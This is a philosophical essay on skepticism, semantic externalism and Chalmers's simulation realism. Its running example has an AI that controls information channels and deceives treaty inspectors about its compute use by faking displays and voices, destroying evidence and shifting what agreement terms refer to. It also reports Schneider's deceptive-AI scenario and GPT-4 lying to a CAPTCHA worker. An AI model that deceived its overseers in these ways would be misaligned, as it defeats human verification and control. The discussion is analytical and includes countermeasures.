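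Brueckner questioned whether I am entitled here to the premise that my word "vat" refers to vats, even though it seems obvious. If I don't know whether I am a brain in a vat, I don't know whether "vat" refers to vats or to bits of a program. Wright replies that I don't need to know this, because whatever language I speak, I can say what one of its words refers to by using the word itself. He gives the example of the Scarlet Pimpernel, the masked hero of a novel. A reader can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" names the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is.

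This reply works only in the first person. Suppose Wright's brain is in a vat in the British Museum, and a visitor tries to prove that it isn't by applying the same argument to Wright's words. The visitor can agree that Wright's word "vat" refers to whatever Wright calls a vat, but she can't conclude that it refers to what she calls a vat, because they may speak different languages. This problem doesn't arise when I argue about my own words, because only one language is involved.

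Wright therefore considers the argument sound. Someone may object that a community of lifelong vat-dwellers could use the same argument to convince themselves that they were not in a vat. Wright answers that they could use the same words, and might even prove something with them, but they would not prove that they were not in a vat.

Anyone who hopes to refute the skeptic without relying on any beliefs about the world still faces a difficulty. If I set aside all those beliefs and apply only the rule that my words refer to what I use them for, I should say that "vat" would refer to vats even if I were a brain in one. I deny this because of my experience of how speakers learn words and interpret one another. Putnam accepted that his reasoning was neither wholly empirical nor wholly independent of experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later argued that the skeptic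 takes her computers, brains and nutrient chemicals from our picture of the world, so we may use that picture in reply. This is a good answer to a skeptic who claims that our own beliefs lead to doubt, but it will not persuade one who refuses to grant us any beliefs to begin with.

Thomas Nagel thought that Putnam's argument, even if sound, would leave him as worried as before. If a brain in a vat can't think the truth about its situation, he reasoned, perhaps he can't think the truth about his own, because he lacks the concepts. Wright largely agrees. He holds that the argument can refute any particular story of this kind that we understand, but that someone in such a predicament couldn't understand the true story.

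### Words that keep their reference

Putnam's chapter also contains an idea that supports a different reply. Perhaps the word "tree", as used by a brain that has always been in a vat, refers to the part of the program that produces the brain's tree experiences. When the brain thinks "There is a tree in front of me", that part of the program is running, so the thought is true. This is a form of veridicalism, the view that people in a skeptical scenario would have mostly true beliefs. On this view, I may be a brain in a vat, but my beliefs about trees would still be mostly true. Chalmers notes that Putnam never commits himself to the theories of reference this reply would require, and never uses the passage to argue against skepticism.

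One of Chalmers's objections is that causal contact may be necessary for reference but not sufficient. Early chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. In Chalmers's example, a real chemical process, deoxygenization, may have caused people to use the word, but "phlogiston" does not refer to that process or to anything else. The vat-dweller's word "tree" could likewise refer to nothing, even though the program causes the brain to use it. "There is a tree in front of me" would then not be true.

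This objection does not affect the argument that I have not always been in a vat, which requires only that the vat-dweller's "vat" not refer to vats. Chalmers's other objection affects both arguments. He calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if a double of the speaker could use it competently, without deferring to anyone else, and refer to something different. "Water" and "tree" are Twin-Earthable, but "and", "zero", "deceive" and "computer" plausibly are not. A double of mine who uses "zero" as I do, without relying on other people's usage, refers to zero wherever he lives.

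If Chalmers is right, someone who has spent her whole life in a simulation means the same thing we do when she asks "Am I in a computer simulation?", and for her the answer is yes. So neither she nor we can use Putnam's argument to rule out being in a simulation, or being deceived by a demon. At best, the argument shows that we are not brains in vats, but leaves open the very similar possibility that we are in a computer simulation.

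The vat-dweller's other beliefs may be false too. Suppose it believes that it can see three objects. If "see", "three" and "object" mean what they mean for us, the vat-dweller does not seem to see three objects, so the belief is false. Its belief that it can see an apple, a banana and an orange is then probably false too, whatever "apple" refers to. Chalmers thinks such beliefs would be true, but his reasons come from structuralism, his view that ordinary claims about the physical world are equivalent to claims about structure.

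Chalmers does not prove that "computer" and "deceive" refer to the same things whatever the speaker's surroundings. A defender of Putnam could insist that every word's reference depends on those surroundings, but she would need an argument other than Twin Earth. We can easily imagine a planet with a different liquid in its lakes. It is much harder to imagine one where people use "deceive" exactly as we do but refer to something other than deception.

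### Recent envatment

Suppose a surgeon put my brain in a vat last night and I noticed nothing. I learned the word "hand" among real hands, so it still refers to hands this morning, and I am wrong to think I have two. Putnam's argument does not apply to me because its opening premise concerns someone who has always been in a vat.

I could still recite the argument, and once my words had come to refer to parts of the program, I might even prove something true with it. But that would not reassure me because, as Wright explains, I want to know whether what I would have meant as a child by "I am not a brain in a vat" is still true. If my words have changed their reference since then, the argument's conclusion is a different claim. This problem doesn't arise for a lifelong vat-dweller, whose words had no earlier meaning.

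The skeptic can make the recent change as large as she likes. In one of Wright's examples, the demon does nothing until yesterday, when he destroys the material world and starts faking everyone's experiences. All our words keep their reference because the past was normal, but nearly everything we believe about the present state of the material world is false.

Chalmers classes recent envatment as a local skeptical hypothesis, because a recently envatted person would still be right about, say, where they went to school. So the example doesn't undermine an argument aimed only at global skepticism. That is a fair defense of Putnam, but it won't help someone who wants to know what is in a particular building today. David Christensen considers recent envatment just as serious a problem as Putnam's version.

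According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam and several others answer that we can rule out recent envatment from what we know about medical technology. Surgeons cannot keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it a convincing world. This is reasonable, but it is an argument from evidence that doesn't use the theory of reference. It would also weaken as the technology improved, and people might not hear of the improvement if an AI controlled news of it.

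### What an inspector means by "chip"

These philosophers' arguments have fairly clear implications for the compute-cap example, though none of them discusses an AI and its inspectors. Engineers built chips and talked about them long before the AI controlled any channel, and the inspectors learned the word "chip" indirectly from those engineers. The word therefore still refers to chips, rather than to figures on a screen, after the AI takes control. If the AI is using 150,000 chips and every display shows 95,000, an inspector who trusts the displays has a false belief about chips.

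Semantic externalism supports this ordinary verdict. On Putnam's view, "chip" refers to things of the same kind as the ones engineers made and named, whatever the inspector now sees. If the word instead referred to whatever fitted the pictures in her head, an AI that controlled those pictures would have a better chance of making her beliefs true. An inspector who has never handled a chip can still refer to chips, just as Oscar can refer to water without knowing what it is made of.

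She can also state her worry: "The AI is deceiving us about how many chips it uses." The word "deceive" keeps its reference if Chalmers is right, and "chip" keeps its reference because of its history. A Putnam-style argument can't show that her worry is unfounded, because she can prove that her word "chip" refers to chips without learning how many are in the building.

### Slow switching

However, words change their reference over time, and an AI might control the channels for a century. Slow switching is the gradual change in what a person's words refer to after a long stay in different surroundings. If someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep, he is wrong at first when he calls the local liquid water. Many externalists would say that his word "water" refers to XYZ after he has drunk the liquid and discussed it with his new neighbors for years, although he never notices a change.

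Philosophers have mostly used this story to ask whether Oscar knows his own thoughts. Mulnix, in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, examines the dispute between Burge, who thinks that Oscar does, and Paul Boghossian, who objects. Burge answers, roughly, that when Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", his thought about his thinking contains the thought it is about. If his surroundings have changed what "water" refers to, they have changed it in both thoughts, so the word refers to the same thing in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* adds that, on the usual view, a person can know something without knowing the conditions that make her knowledge possible, so Oscar can know what he is thinking without knowing any chemistry.

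Boghossian objects that knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant alternatives. In a zoo where half the "zebras" are painted mules, a visitor doesn't know that the animal in front of her is a zebra, even if it is one. If people are actually moved between planets, the possibility that Oscar is thinking about XYZ is a relevant alternative, and he can't rule it out by reflection.

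Burge seems to be right about a thought while Oscar is having it, but a problem arises when Oscar compares it with an older one. Wright notes that we normally trust people's reports of what they used to believe, and that this is reasonable because the surroundings that give words their reference seldom change unnoticed. Similarly, we recognize faces reliably because the world contains few look-alikes. In a long-lasting AI-mediated information environment, the surroundings that fix reference might change unnoticed more often.

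Suppose that people three generations after the takeover have never seen a data center or met anyone who has. They learn to say "The AI is in compliance" when a public display is green, and they correct children who say it when the display is red. An externalist could argue that, after long enough, "compliance" refers to a state of the display, so "The AI is in compliance" is true whenever the display is green, however many chips the AI is using.

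I don't think the argument would be very strong as long as people still regarded the display as evidence of something else. They would say that a broken display could be green when the AI was not in compliance, which makes no sense if compliance just is a green display. "Compliance" is also defined as "using at most 100,000 chips", and "100,000" is unlikely to change its reference. For "compliance" to change its reference, people would have to forget the definition, or "chip" would have to change its reference too. "Chip" might instead come to refer to nothing, like "phlogiston".

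If the change did happen, a case from Wright shows what would follow. He imagines fearing that someone will secretly move him to a perfect copy of Earth, away from his family and friends, and leave him there for the rest of his life. After perhaps ten years, his word "Edinburgh" would refer to the copy of Edinburgh. He could then try to calm himself with an argument like Putnam's: my word "Edinburgh" refers to Edinburgh, and in the language of people who have spent ten years on the copy it doesn't, so I haven't spent ten years there. The argument would be sound whenever he repeated it, because "the copy" would by then refer to the original Earth, but it wouldn't stop the move or bring back his family.

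Even if the people with the green display had true beliefs about it, they would not have the protection that the agreement was supposed to provide. Their grandparents wanted to limit the number of chips because of what an AI can do with a lot of computing power, and an AI can do the same things whatever "compliance" refers to.

The change of reference would make the deception harder to discover. Someone who read the original agreement would take its words in their new sense and conclude that the AI had always kept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes Boghossian's related worry that Burge's kind of self-knowledge may not protect people from simple logical mistakes. An old woman might remember that the AI was in compliance when she was young, observe that it is in compliance now, and infer that it has not changed. If the word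 "compliance" changed its reference in between, her inference is invalid, and she can't find the mistake by thinking it over.

People could easily keep the meaning of the agreement from drifting. On Putnam's account, a speaker can fix the reference of "water" by pointing at a glass of it, and the word then covers whatever is the same kind of liquid. Inspectors could likewise keep an actual chip where the AI cannot reach it, and define the agreement's "chip" by comparison with it. They would still have to go and count the chips.

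Even people who had lost the old meanings could suspect that something was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a minimal description of such a predicament by Thorpe and Wright (2022), in which there are facts that we can't refer to but that would matter enormously to us if we knew them. A person can state this with only a few very general concepts, such as thinking, referring and mattering. But the description is too general to help an inspector decide where to look.

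### When the experts are AIs

Much of what we mean depends on experts. Oscar doesn't know what distinguishes water from XYZ, and he leaves that to chemists. This differs from Hardwig's reliance on a mechanic to tell him whether his carburetor needed rebuilding. Someone who defers about meaning relies on the mechanic to decide which parts of the engine count as a carburetor.

If people came to treat AI systems as the experts, those systems might gain some influence over what human words refer to. Suppose an AI designs a module that does the work of ten chips and classifies it as a memory unit. An inspector who uses "chip" for whatever the experts call a chip would leave these modules out of her count. Her report that the site has fewer than 100,000 chips might then be true, although nobody who signed the agreement would have accepted it.

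How far this could go depends on the word. On Putnam's view, a chemist who declares that XYZ is water is mistaken, because whether something is water depends on the nature of the liquid, which no expert can change by announcement. But the community's usage determines what counts as a "sofa", and experts can change that usage. "Chip", as a term in an agreement, is probably closer to "sofa", because people choose where to draw its boundary, and different purposes call for different boundaries.

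A speaker can also refuse to defer to others about what a word means. Chalmers considers a community that uses "zero" for the number one. A person who goes along with the others refers to one, but a person who has her own understanding of the word can still use it for zero. Inspectors could do the same by writing the definition into the agreement in terms they understand themselves, for example by counting processors by their performance relative to an H100. The AI's module would then count as ten chips whatever the AI called it, though the inspectors would still have to measure its real performance.

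### Whether a totally deceived being has thoughts

A more radical reply to skepticism, especially associated with the philosopher James Conant, denies that Descartes's victim has any beliefs, whether false, as the skeptic claims, or true, as the veridicalist claims. On this view, to be under an illusion, one must represent the world as being some way that it isn't. A being that has never had any contact with a world or with other people can't represent anything, so it can't be under an illusion.

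This reply needs a theory of what thinking requires, which the work of Robert Brandom or John McDowell could supply. For Brandom, having beliefs depends on taking part in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a shirt is olive commits herself to its being green and gives up the right to call it red, and other people hold her to this. A mind alone with a demon has no one to hold it to its commitments. For McDowell, thought depends on being able to perceive and act successfully. Illusions are failures of an ability that sometimes succeeds, and a being that could never succeed would lack the ability.

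Brandom's and McDowell's theories may differ on Putnam's brains in vats. Brandom might count the brains as thinkers because they talk to one another, but McDowell would ask what they have ever perceived. A brain only recently put in a vat is an especially difficult case for McDowell. He allows that a brain that once had a body may differ from one that never did, because its memories might still connect it to the world.

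An essay posted online applies this reply to people living in worlds made by AI. Some enthusiasts hope that after very powerful AI arrives, each person will live in a private simulation that satisfies her every wish, with simulated companions who want whatever she wants. The essay argues that if the radical reply is correct, people living this way would eventually have no thoughts or experiences. On Brandom's theory, this is because they would lack companions who hold them to what they say, and on McDowell's, because they would lack an environment to cope with. They wouldn't be unhappy about this, because they couldn't want or regret anything. The essay doesn't claim to have shown that this would happen. A reader who finds the conclusion absurd can take it as a reason to reject the theories that lead to it.

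The obvious objection is that a simulated world with simulated people might provide enough of an environment and enough company. The author answers that we would then have to say the same about Descartes's imaginary room and friends, and the reply to skepticism would fail. This answer seems too hasty, because Descartes's friends may be mere appearances, whereas a sophisticated simulated companion could remember what a person had said, disagree with her and demand reasons. Brandom's theory doesn't require the other participants to be human. The author is more convincing about companions who never disagree, but such companions are a special feature of these private paradises.

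The essay concerns only people completely immersed in a simulation, and the inspectors in the compute-cap example are not. They argue with each other about what the meters show, and they find their way to work and back. By both Brandom's and McDowell's standards, they have thoughts about the world, including the false thought that the AI is using 95,000 chips.

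## Chalmers's argument that a simulated world is a real one

The philosopher O. K. Bouwsma defended a version of veridicalism in *Descartes' Evil Genius* (1949), before Putnam wrote about brains in vats. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion but thinks Bouwsma's argument for it fails.

### Bouwsma's undiscoverable illusion

In Bouwsma's story, the demon first makes a world out of paper. A young man called Tom soon notices, because he knows how paper differs from flowers and people. The demon then makes a world that looks, feels and smells exactly like the ordinary one, and no test Tom can carry out reveals anything wrong. Only the demon can tell that the flowers are illusions, using a sense that humans lack. Bouwsma concludes that the demon has deceived nobody, because people use the word "illusion" for things they could discover, as Tom did with the paper, and not for differences that only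 a demon could sense.

Chalmers objects that we understand what an undiscoverable illusion would be. The compute-cap example supports him. Suppose the AI runs 150,000 chips for a year, then destroys 50,000 of them and every trace of them. Nobody can ever find out, but an inspector who believed there were 95,000 chips was still wrong.

Bouwsma's conclusion might still follow from a more general theory such as verificationism, which holds that a claim has meaning only if somebody could check it. Chalmers rejects verificationism and points out an awkward consequence. An outsider who can see the demon at work could truthfully say "Tom is the victim of a demon", but Tom could not truthfully say the same of himself, because he cannot check it. On Chalmers's view, Tom could truthfully say that he is the victim of a demon and also be right about the flowers.

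### What the world would be made of

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, defines a matrix as an artificially designed computer simulation of a world. The Matrix Hypothesis is the claim that I have always been connected to one, so that my mind gets its inputs from the simulation and sends its outputs back to it. Until shortly before he wrote the paper, Chalmers thought it obvious that someone in this position would be wrong about nearly everything. He changed his mind after comparing the hypothesis with a combination of three other claims:

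1. Physical processes consist of computational processes, much as molecules consist of atoms.
2. Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
3. My mind is outside physical space and time but interacts with things in it.

Each claim has had supporters. A few scientists have suggested that the universe is fundamentally a kind of computer, many religious people believe in a creator outside space and time, and Descartes believed something like the claim about minds. None of the claims implies that tables or hands don't exist, and Christians who think that God made the world still believe in both.

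If the creators also designed the computation as a simulation of a world, Chalmers argues, the combined claims describe the same situation as the Matrix Hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one description should accept the other. Finding out that we are in a matrix would be like finding out about quantum mechanics. We would learn something surprising about what tables are made of, but tables would still exist.

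Chalmers argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate our physics, with an element for every particle, could turn out to be what our physics consists of. This is his reply to the objection that a simulation of a physical process is not a physical process, so the computation in a matrix only imitates electrons, even if some other computation might underlie real ones. He also thinks it makes no difference what machinery carries out the computation or why anyone built it. If physicists found a layer of computation beneath electrons, they would not stop believing in electrons when they learned that somebody had intended it as a model.

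Chalmers adds the condition that the computation must be connected to our experiences in the right way, so a simulation with nobody connected to it is only a simulation. When I see a table, the processes that simulate the table must be among the causes of my seeing it.

Chalmers argues that a brain in a vat can be right when it thinks it is walking in the sun, because the brain is in a dark laboratory but the person is not. Similarly, if Descartes was right that the mind is nonphysical, sunlight never falls on a person's mind, but the person can still be outdoors in the sun.

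### Replacing physical words with roles

The 2003 argument relies on what we would say about particular cases, such as a layer of computation beneath the electrons. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), Chalmers offers a theory that would explain why we say these things. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds, gives the idea in miniature:

1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
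2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play the photon role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

The full argument needs a way to describe a word's role without using the word, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey invented one. For example, a simple theory of mass might be: "The more mass a thing has, the harder it is to push and the heavier it feels." To remove the word "mass", we say only that some quantity does what the theory describes: "There is a quantity such that the more of it a thing has, the harder it is to push and the heavier it feels." This is a Ramsey sentence. In symbols, if the original theory is T(mass), its Ramsey sentence is ∃φ T(φ), where ∃φ means "there is some φ such that".

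"Push" is a physical word too, so it has to go as well. In the end, the only words left are those of logic and mathematics, words for conscious experiences such as a feeling of heaviness, and a few general terms such as "cause", "law" and "object". Chalmers calls claims in this vocabulary structural. Statements about particular things can be translated in the same way. "There is an object with a mass of two kilograms three meters from me" becomes, roughly:

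∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (φ plays the mass role, ψ plays the distance role, φ(x) = 2, and ψ(x, me) = 3)

Early structuralists hoped to describe the world using only logic and mathematics. In the late 1920s, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed that such a description is too easy to satisfy. If a world contains enough objects, some arbitrary grouping of them will always fit the pattern, so a large enough heap of sand would satisfy a description of our physics. Chalmers therefore requires that the properties be reasonably natural and have real causal relations to one another. Without this requirement, the claim that our beliefs are true in a simulation would be nearly trivial, because they would be true almost anywhere.

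Philosophers disagree about whether "mass" is equivalent to any description of this kind. Chalmers concedes that it can't be equivalent to a whole theory, because mass could still exist even if physicists had part of the theory wrong, so only a core role matters. He also thinks the argument could work without exact equivalence, provided someone who knew the full structure of the world could work out the truths about mass from that structure.

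### From structure to true beliefs

Chalmers first considers complete simulations, which model a whole universe and give the person inside the same experiences as the original. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a structural claim.
2. If a positive physical claim's structural equivalent is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.
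3. So if a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.

A positive claim is about what there is, not what there isn't. The argument has to be limited to positive claims because a simulated world comes with extra things, such as the computer that runs it.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that simulations copy causal structure. In a simulated game of billiards, each ball corresponds to a data structure, and each of its properties corresponds to a value. When one ball would knock another across the table, the first ball's data change the second ball's data, and the person watching has the same experience as in an unsimulated game. Chalmers thinks much the same is true of a demon who keeps track of an entire world. The demon must have something in his mind for every particle, and these mental items must affect one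 another as the particles would.

A simulation's structure still differs in some ways from the original's. Its quantities are less fundamental, its causes work through a processor, and somebody might change its laws or switch it off. Chalmers asks what we would say if we discovered the same things about an unsimulated world. If mass turned out to depend on something deeper, or the law of gravitation held only in our part of the cosmos, or a god carried out every act of causation, nobody would conclude that there was no mass. This is a good reply, because it shows that something can be mass without the features that a simulation lacks. But a physicist's belief that mass is fundamental might still be true in the ordinary world and false in the simulation.

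If Chalmers's argument works, the closure argument fails at its "if" premise. I may be unable to rule out the demon, but this does not threaten my knowledge that I have hands if I would have them either way. The skeptic could try to restore the premise by specifying that the demon makes all my beliefs false. Chalmers replies that this description is probably incoherent, and that the scenarios people have in mind don't fit it.

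The argument also lets a structuralist accept Bostrom's head count without doubting her ordinary beliefs. In the worked example, about ten people in eleven were simulated. Even at those odds, she can remain just as confident that she has hands, because she doesn't have to settle whether she is simulated before believing that she has them.

### Experiences that nothing explains

A skeptic can describe scenarios that contain no model of a world at all. Random stimulation might happen to produce a perfectly orderly stream of experience, or there might be no external world, only a series of experiences that is orderly by luck. Chalmers concedes that our physical beliefs would be false in these cases, because nothing in the surroundings would have the required structure. He therefore combines structuralism with inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting the hypothesis that best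 explains the evidence:

1. In scenarios where something explains our experiences, many of our physical beliefs are true.
2. Inference to the best explanation rules out the scenarios where nothing does.
3. So we can either rule out a given scenario or conclude that most of our physical beliefs are true in it.

Other philosophers, such as Bertrand Russell, had used inference to the best explanation to argue that the ordinary world is a more likely cause of our experiences than a demon. This is hard to show, since a simulation can also explain our experiences quite well. Chalmers needs only the much weaker claim that some explanation is better than coincidence.

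The conclusion does not follow because it replaces the opening premise's "many" with "most". A conclusion about "many" would be enough against a skeptic who claims that we might be wrong about everything, but it would be a weaker result.

The opening premise is that every explanation of our experiences includes enough structure to make our beliefs true, which is also a bolder claim than any in the argument about complete simulations. Chalmers considers someone whose experiences come from a demon one day, a dream the next, and a simulation the day after. If her house looks the same every morning, something must explain why the sources agree, and the most natural explanation is that they all use a single model. This is a plausible judgment about which explanations are likely, but it doesn't prove that no others exist.

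A harder case comes from physics, where some theories predict that in an infinite universe, particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a brain exactly like mine, with my present experiences. Chalmers answers that if I were such a brain, I would have no reason to trust the physics that led me to suspect it. Most brains formed by chance would have chaotic experiences, so the orderliness of mine is evidence that I am not one of them.

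### The Empire State Building and the two meanings of "having mass"

The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms. A perfect simulation of it might run on circuits that weigh a few grams. If mass were just a matter of structure, a simulated building with the same structure would also have a mass of 331 million kilograms, which it clearly does not.

Chalmers answers by distinguishing a role from whatever fills it. "Mass" refers to the property that fills the mass role in the speaker's own surroundings. Similarly, "the mayor" refers to different people in different towns, even if the office has the same duties in each.

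If we are not in a simulation, our word "mass" refers to a property that isn't computational. A simulated Empire State Building lacks that property but has what Chalmers calls virtual mass, which plays the same role inside the simulation. If we have always been in a simulation, "mass" has always referred to a computational property, and the Empire State Building has 331 million kilograms of it. Chalmers compares this change of viewpoint to the line drawing of a cube that seems to face one way and then the other.

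Some words refer to the role itself. "Computer" is probably one, since anything that does the right things is a computer, whatever it is made of. "Belief" and "philosopher" may be others. The argument against skepticism works both for these words and for words that refer to whatever fills a role, because in a simulation the role exists and something fills it.

An inspector looking at a virtual model of a data center is like someone looking at the simulated skyscraper from outside the simulation. The model may show 95,000 chips in perfect detail, but those chips are virtual, and the agreement limits the physical chips in the building.

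### Hanley on words for kinds of things

Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, argues against the claim in Chalmers's 2003 paper that most of our ordinary beliefs would be true in a simulation. In that paper, Chalmers treats words such as "Tucson" and "hair" as Twin-Earthable, but not "friend" or "action".

Suppose a brain in a vat in Tucson, Arizona, has experiences of living somewhere green and rainy. It has had no contact with Tucson that would let it refer to the place, so its thought "I am not in Tucson" isn't a mistake about the real Tucson. But Hanley thinks "desert" and "city" may work more like "friend" than like "Tucson", because words for kinds also cover things the speaker has never come across. The brain's word "city" seems to cover the city around its vat, so its belief "I am not in a desert city" would be false, or perhaps both true and false. Hanley argues that since we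 can't be sure which of our words work this way, we can't be sure how many of our beliefs would still be true if we were brains in vats.

A structuralist could insist that simulated cities are a different kind of thing from cities outside the simulation, because simulated cities are made of bits. Hanley replies that the outside world might also be made of bits. Cities in both worlds would then be the same kind of thing, and nobody inside the simulation could tell.

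Chalmers's earlier answer about the dark room also seems to apply to the desert city. The brain is in Tucson, but the person's location depends on the world that her senses and movements connect her to. That answer doesn't help with another of Hanley's examples, the belief that there is no world in which I am in a vat, but Chalmers can admit that this belief would be false.

Hanley's main examples are also beliefs that something is not the case, and the 2018 argument covers only positive claims. So Hanley hasn't shown that a person in a simulation would be wrong to believe she has hands, though he does show that her beliefs about what the world does not contain are at much greater risk of being false.

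### Vogel on space

Vogel (2019), in *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism*, disputes the premise that physical claims are equivalent to structural ones. He argues that two properties can have all the same causes and effects and still be different. Spatial distance, for example, obeys necessary truths that other relations with the same causes and effects need not obey. One such truth may be that the route from A to C through B can never be shorter than the direct route. A computer could store numbers that play the same causal role as distances, but a programmer could presumably enter three that break this rule.

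Chalmers agrees that space is the hardest case for his view. Many people feel that they know what it is for something to be square or nearby in a way that no description of causes could capture, and this may be why a simulated world seems unreal to them. He thinks this feeling misleads us about what our words require. Color is an easier case. Science has found only complicated physical properties that cause us to see red, not the simple, intrinsic redness that may seem to coat an apple. We still correctly say that apples are red. Likewise, tables are solid even though they are mostly empty space.

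According to Chalmers, "distance" refers to whatever plays a certain role in movement, interaction and perception. Things usually move continuously and affect each other more when they are close together, and their positions normally cause certain experiences. In relativity theory, lengths depend on the observer's motion, and some physicists think that space is not fundamental. Even if they are right, people can still be six feet tall. Chalmers adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether these theories are true, since it concerns only what we would say if they were.

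He also points out that Vogel mostly targets a version of structuralism that identifies mass or distance with the role it plays. Chalmers's own version lets two different properties fill the same role, as mass and virtual mass do. This answers part of the objection, though the point about necessary truths is harder to dismiss. We would clearly still talk about mass if it turned out not to be fundamental, but it is less clear that we would still talk about distance if a detour could be shorter than the straight path.

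If Vogel is right about ordinary beliefs, Chalmers can still argue that beliefs about the structure of the world would be true in a simulation, even if beliefs about space as it is in itself were not.

### Helton on other minds

Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, grants for the sake of argument that a simulation can contain trains, and asks whether it must also contain other people's thoughts and feelings. She imagines that you are a brain in a vat whose simulators died long ago. Nearly eight billion people seem to share your world, but each is a "brute force" program, in effect an enormous table that lists a suitable response to every situation. They talk and behave as people would, but they have no thoughts or feelings.

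The philosopher Ned Block, who introduced these brute-force programs, thought they would have the intelligence of a toaster. Helton extends the point to feelings and the rest of mental life, then builds a closure argument. The argument is that if I know my friend feels joy, then I know I am not surrounded by brute-force programs. But I don't know that I am not surrounded by them, so I don't know that my friend feels joy.

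A structuralist would have to say that a look-up table could feel joy, because it fills the role of a joyful person as far as anyone can observe. Helton finds this very hard to believe. If we discovered that trains ran on a vast look-up table, we might not care much and go on calling them trains, but we would be horrified to discover the same about our friends and would conclude that they had never felt anything.

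The popular theory that mental states are defined by their functions doesn't solve the problem, because those functions include how one mental state leads to another. A look-up table produces the right behavior without these inner connections. Block's verdict is the usual one, though not all philosophers accept it.

Helton's argument concerns Chalmers's further suggestion that once we have dealt with doubts about physical claims, we have little reason left to doubt other claims about the external world. It doesn't challenge the three-step argument about physical claims. Chalmers doesn't count knowledge of other minds among the results. Even if everyone else lacked consciousness, he writes, there could still be a square object in front of me. In the 2003 paper, he avoids the problem for simulations in which each person we meet has their own brain connected to the machine, and notes that the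 question of other minds arises whether or not we are in a simulation.

The two philosophers agree that the argument leaves out other minds, and Helton stresses how much depends on them. Without other minds, nobody else would want or believe anything, and many descriptions of what people do would also be false. A child's hands might still move sand, but she could not be building a sand castle, because that requires intending to build one. Judges could not deliberate, and the inventors of free jazz could not have meant to challenge bebop.

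### Reports from supposed inspectors

"An inspector counted the racks" is also a description of this kind. Suppose headquarters hears a voice on the telephone report 95,000 chips, and the AI produced the voice. Headquarters can be right that the telephone exists and is making sounds like an inspector's, but it is wrong to believe that somebody walked along the racks, counted them, and meant to report what she found. Structuralism can't make this belief true, because no imitation of an inspector's behavior is an inspection.

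A source can be useful without a mind, as a turnstile is when it counts visitors. But people trust a turnstile because they know how it works, and they trust an inspector for reasons that mostly concern her mind. They think she wants to do her job properly, would be ashamed to lie, and has no reason to protect the AI. If there is no inspector, none of these reasons applies, and people have only a number from an unknown source. Hardwig's chain of authority would then not end with anyone who had counted the racks.

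The imitation could also have a mind. If the AI has beliefs and intentions, the mind behind the voice on the telephone is that of the AI being examined. So in the compute-cap example, people need to know who is speaking as well as whether anybody is. They are in a far better position to find out than Helton's lonely brain, because they already know many real people and can send one of them to the building.

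### Which beliefs the argument protects

If Chalmers's premises are true, a person who has always lived in a complete simulation is right about most ordinary physical things. She has hands, there is a table in front of her, and the table has roughly the mass and shape she thinks it has. Chalmers does not claim to defend her beliefs about whether mass or space is fundamental, what other people think and feel, whether the future will resemble the past, or whether her own reasoning is sound. He also sets aside local hypotheses, such as that the zebra she sees is a mule painted to look like one.

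Chalmers's argument also doesn't cover negative claims. He accepts that there is a real question about how we can know "that there is not more to the world than what we find here". For an inspector, this question matters most, because the agreement allows at most 100,000 chips, and the AI has complied only if there are no more than that. She could be right about every chip she has seen and still be wrong about whether others exist.

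Learning that she and the AI had both been in a simulation from the start wouldn't help her either. Her chips, the racks and the meters would then be made of bits, but the AI could still be using 150,000 of those chips while its displays showed 95,000.

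## Local deception in a real world

If Chalmers's argument works, people who have always lived in a simulation are right about most ordinary physical things, but somebody could still deceive them about the rest. Two commentators pressed this point in a 2024 symposium on his book *Reality+* in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, argues that a deceptive AI might have built our world to mislead us. Schwitzgebel, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that a simulated world might be too small to contain much of what we care about. Both accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a simulated table is a real table.

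### Schneider's Pandora

Schneider imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora, who wants to create a world as different from her own as possible. She gives it different laws of nature, a fake history and an invented religion. She then fills it with AI systems that spread disinformation on its internet and learn from how people react.

Schneider calls a simulation illusory if its maker tries to deceive the inhabitants on a large scale. A climate model leaves out a great deal, but it isn't illusory in her sense because the scientists who build it want to get the climate right. The simulation in *The Matrix* is illusory because it shows people the world of the past and keeps them ignorant of the war that followed.

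Her case that we might be living in an illusory simulation has three steps:

1. Bostrom's simulation argument gives us reason to think that we are in a simulation.
2. If we are, a superintelligent AI probably built it.
3. An AI of that kind might well be deceptive.

Schneider assumes the first step and draws on astrobiology for the second. The historian Steven Dick estimates the maximum age of intelligent life elsewhere at 1.7 to 8 billion years. Some writers think that once a species can send radio signals into space, it has perhaps a few hundred years before it merges with its AI systems or is replaced by them. Schneider doubts that this always happens, but she expects it of the most advanced civilizations, which would be most able to simulate a world.

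Her evidence for the last step comes from AI safety. It is hard to work out a model's reasons from its billions of parameters, and models have already lied. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight.

Schneider says the likelihood of an illusory world "may not even reach ten percent", but she thinks that is still too high to dismiss as fiction. Her figure assumes the simulation argument is correct, so anyone who doubts the argument should give a lower one. In his book, Chalmers puts the chance that we are in a simulation at 25% or more, and ten percent of 25% gives a 2.5% chance of an illusory world. Schwitzgebel puts the chance of a simulation between 0.1% and 1%, which would make the chance of an illusory world at most 0.1%.

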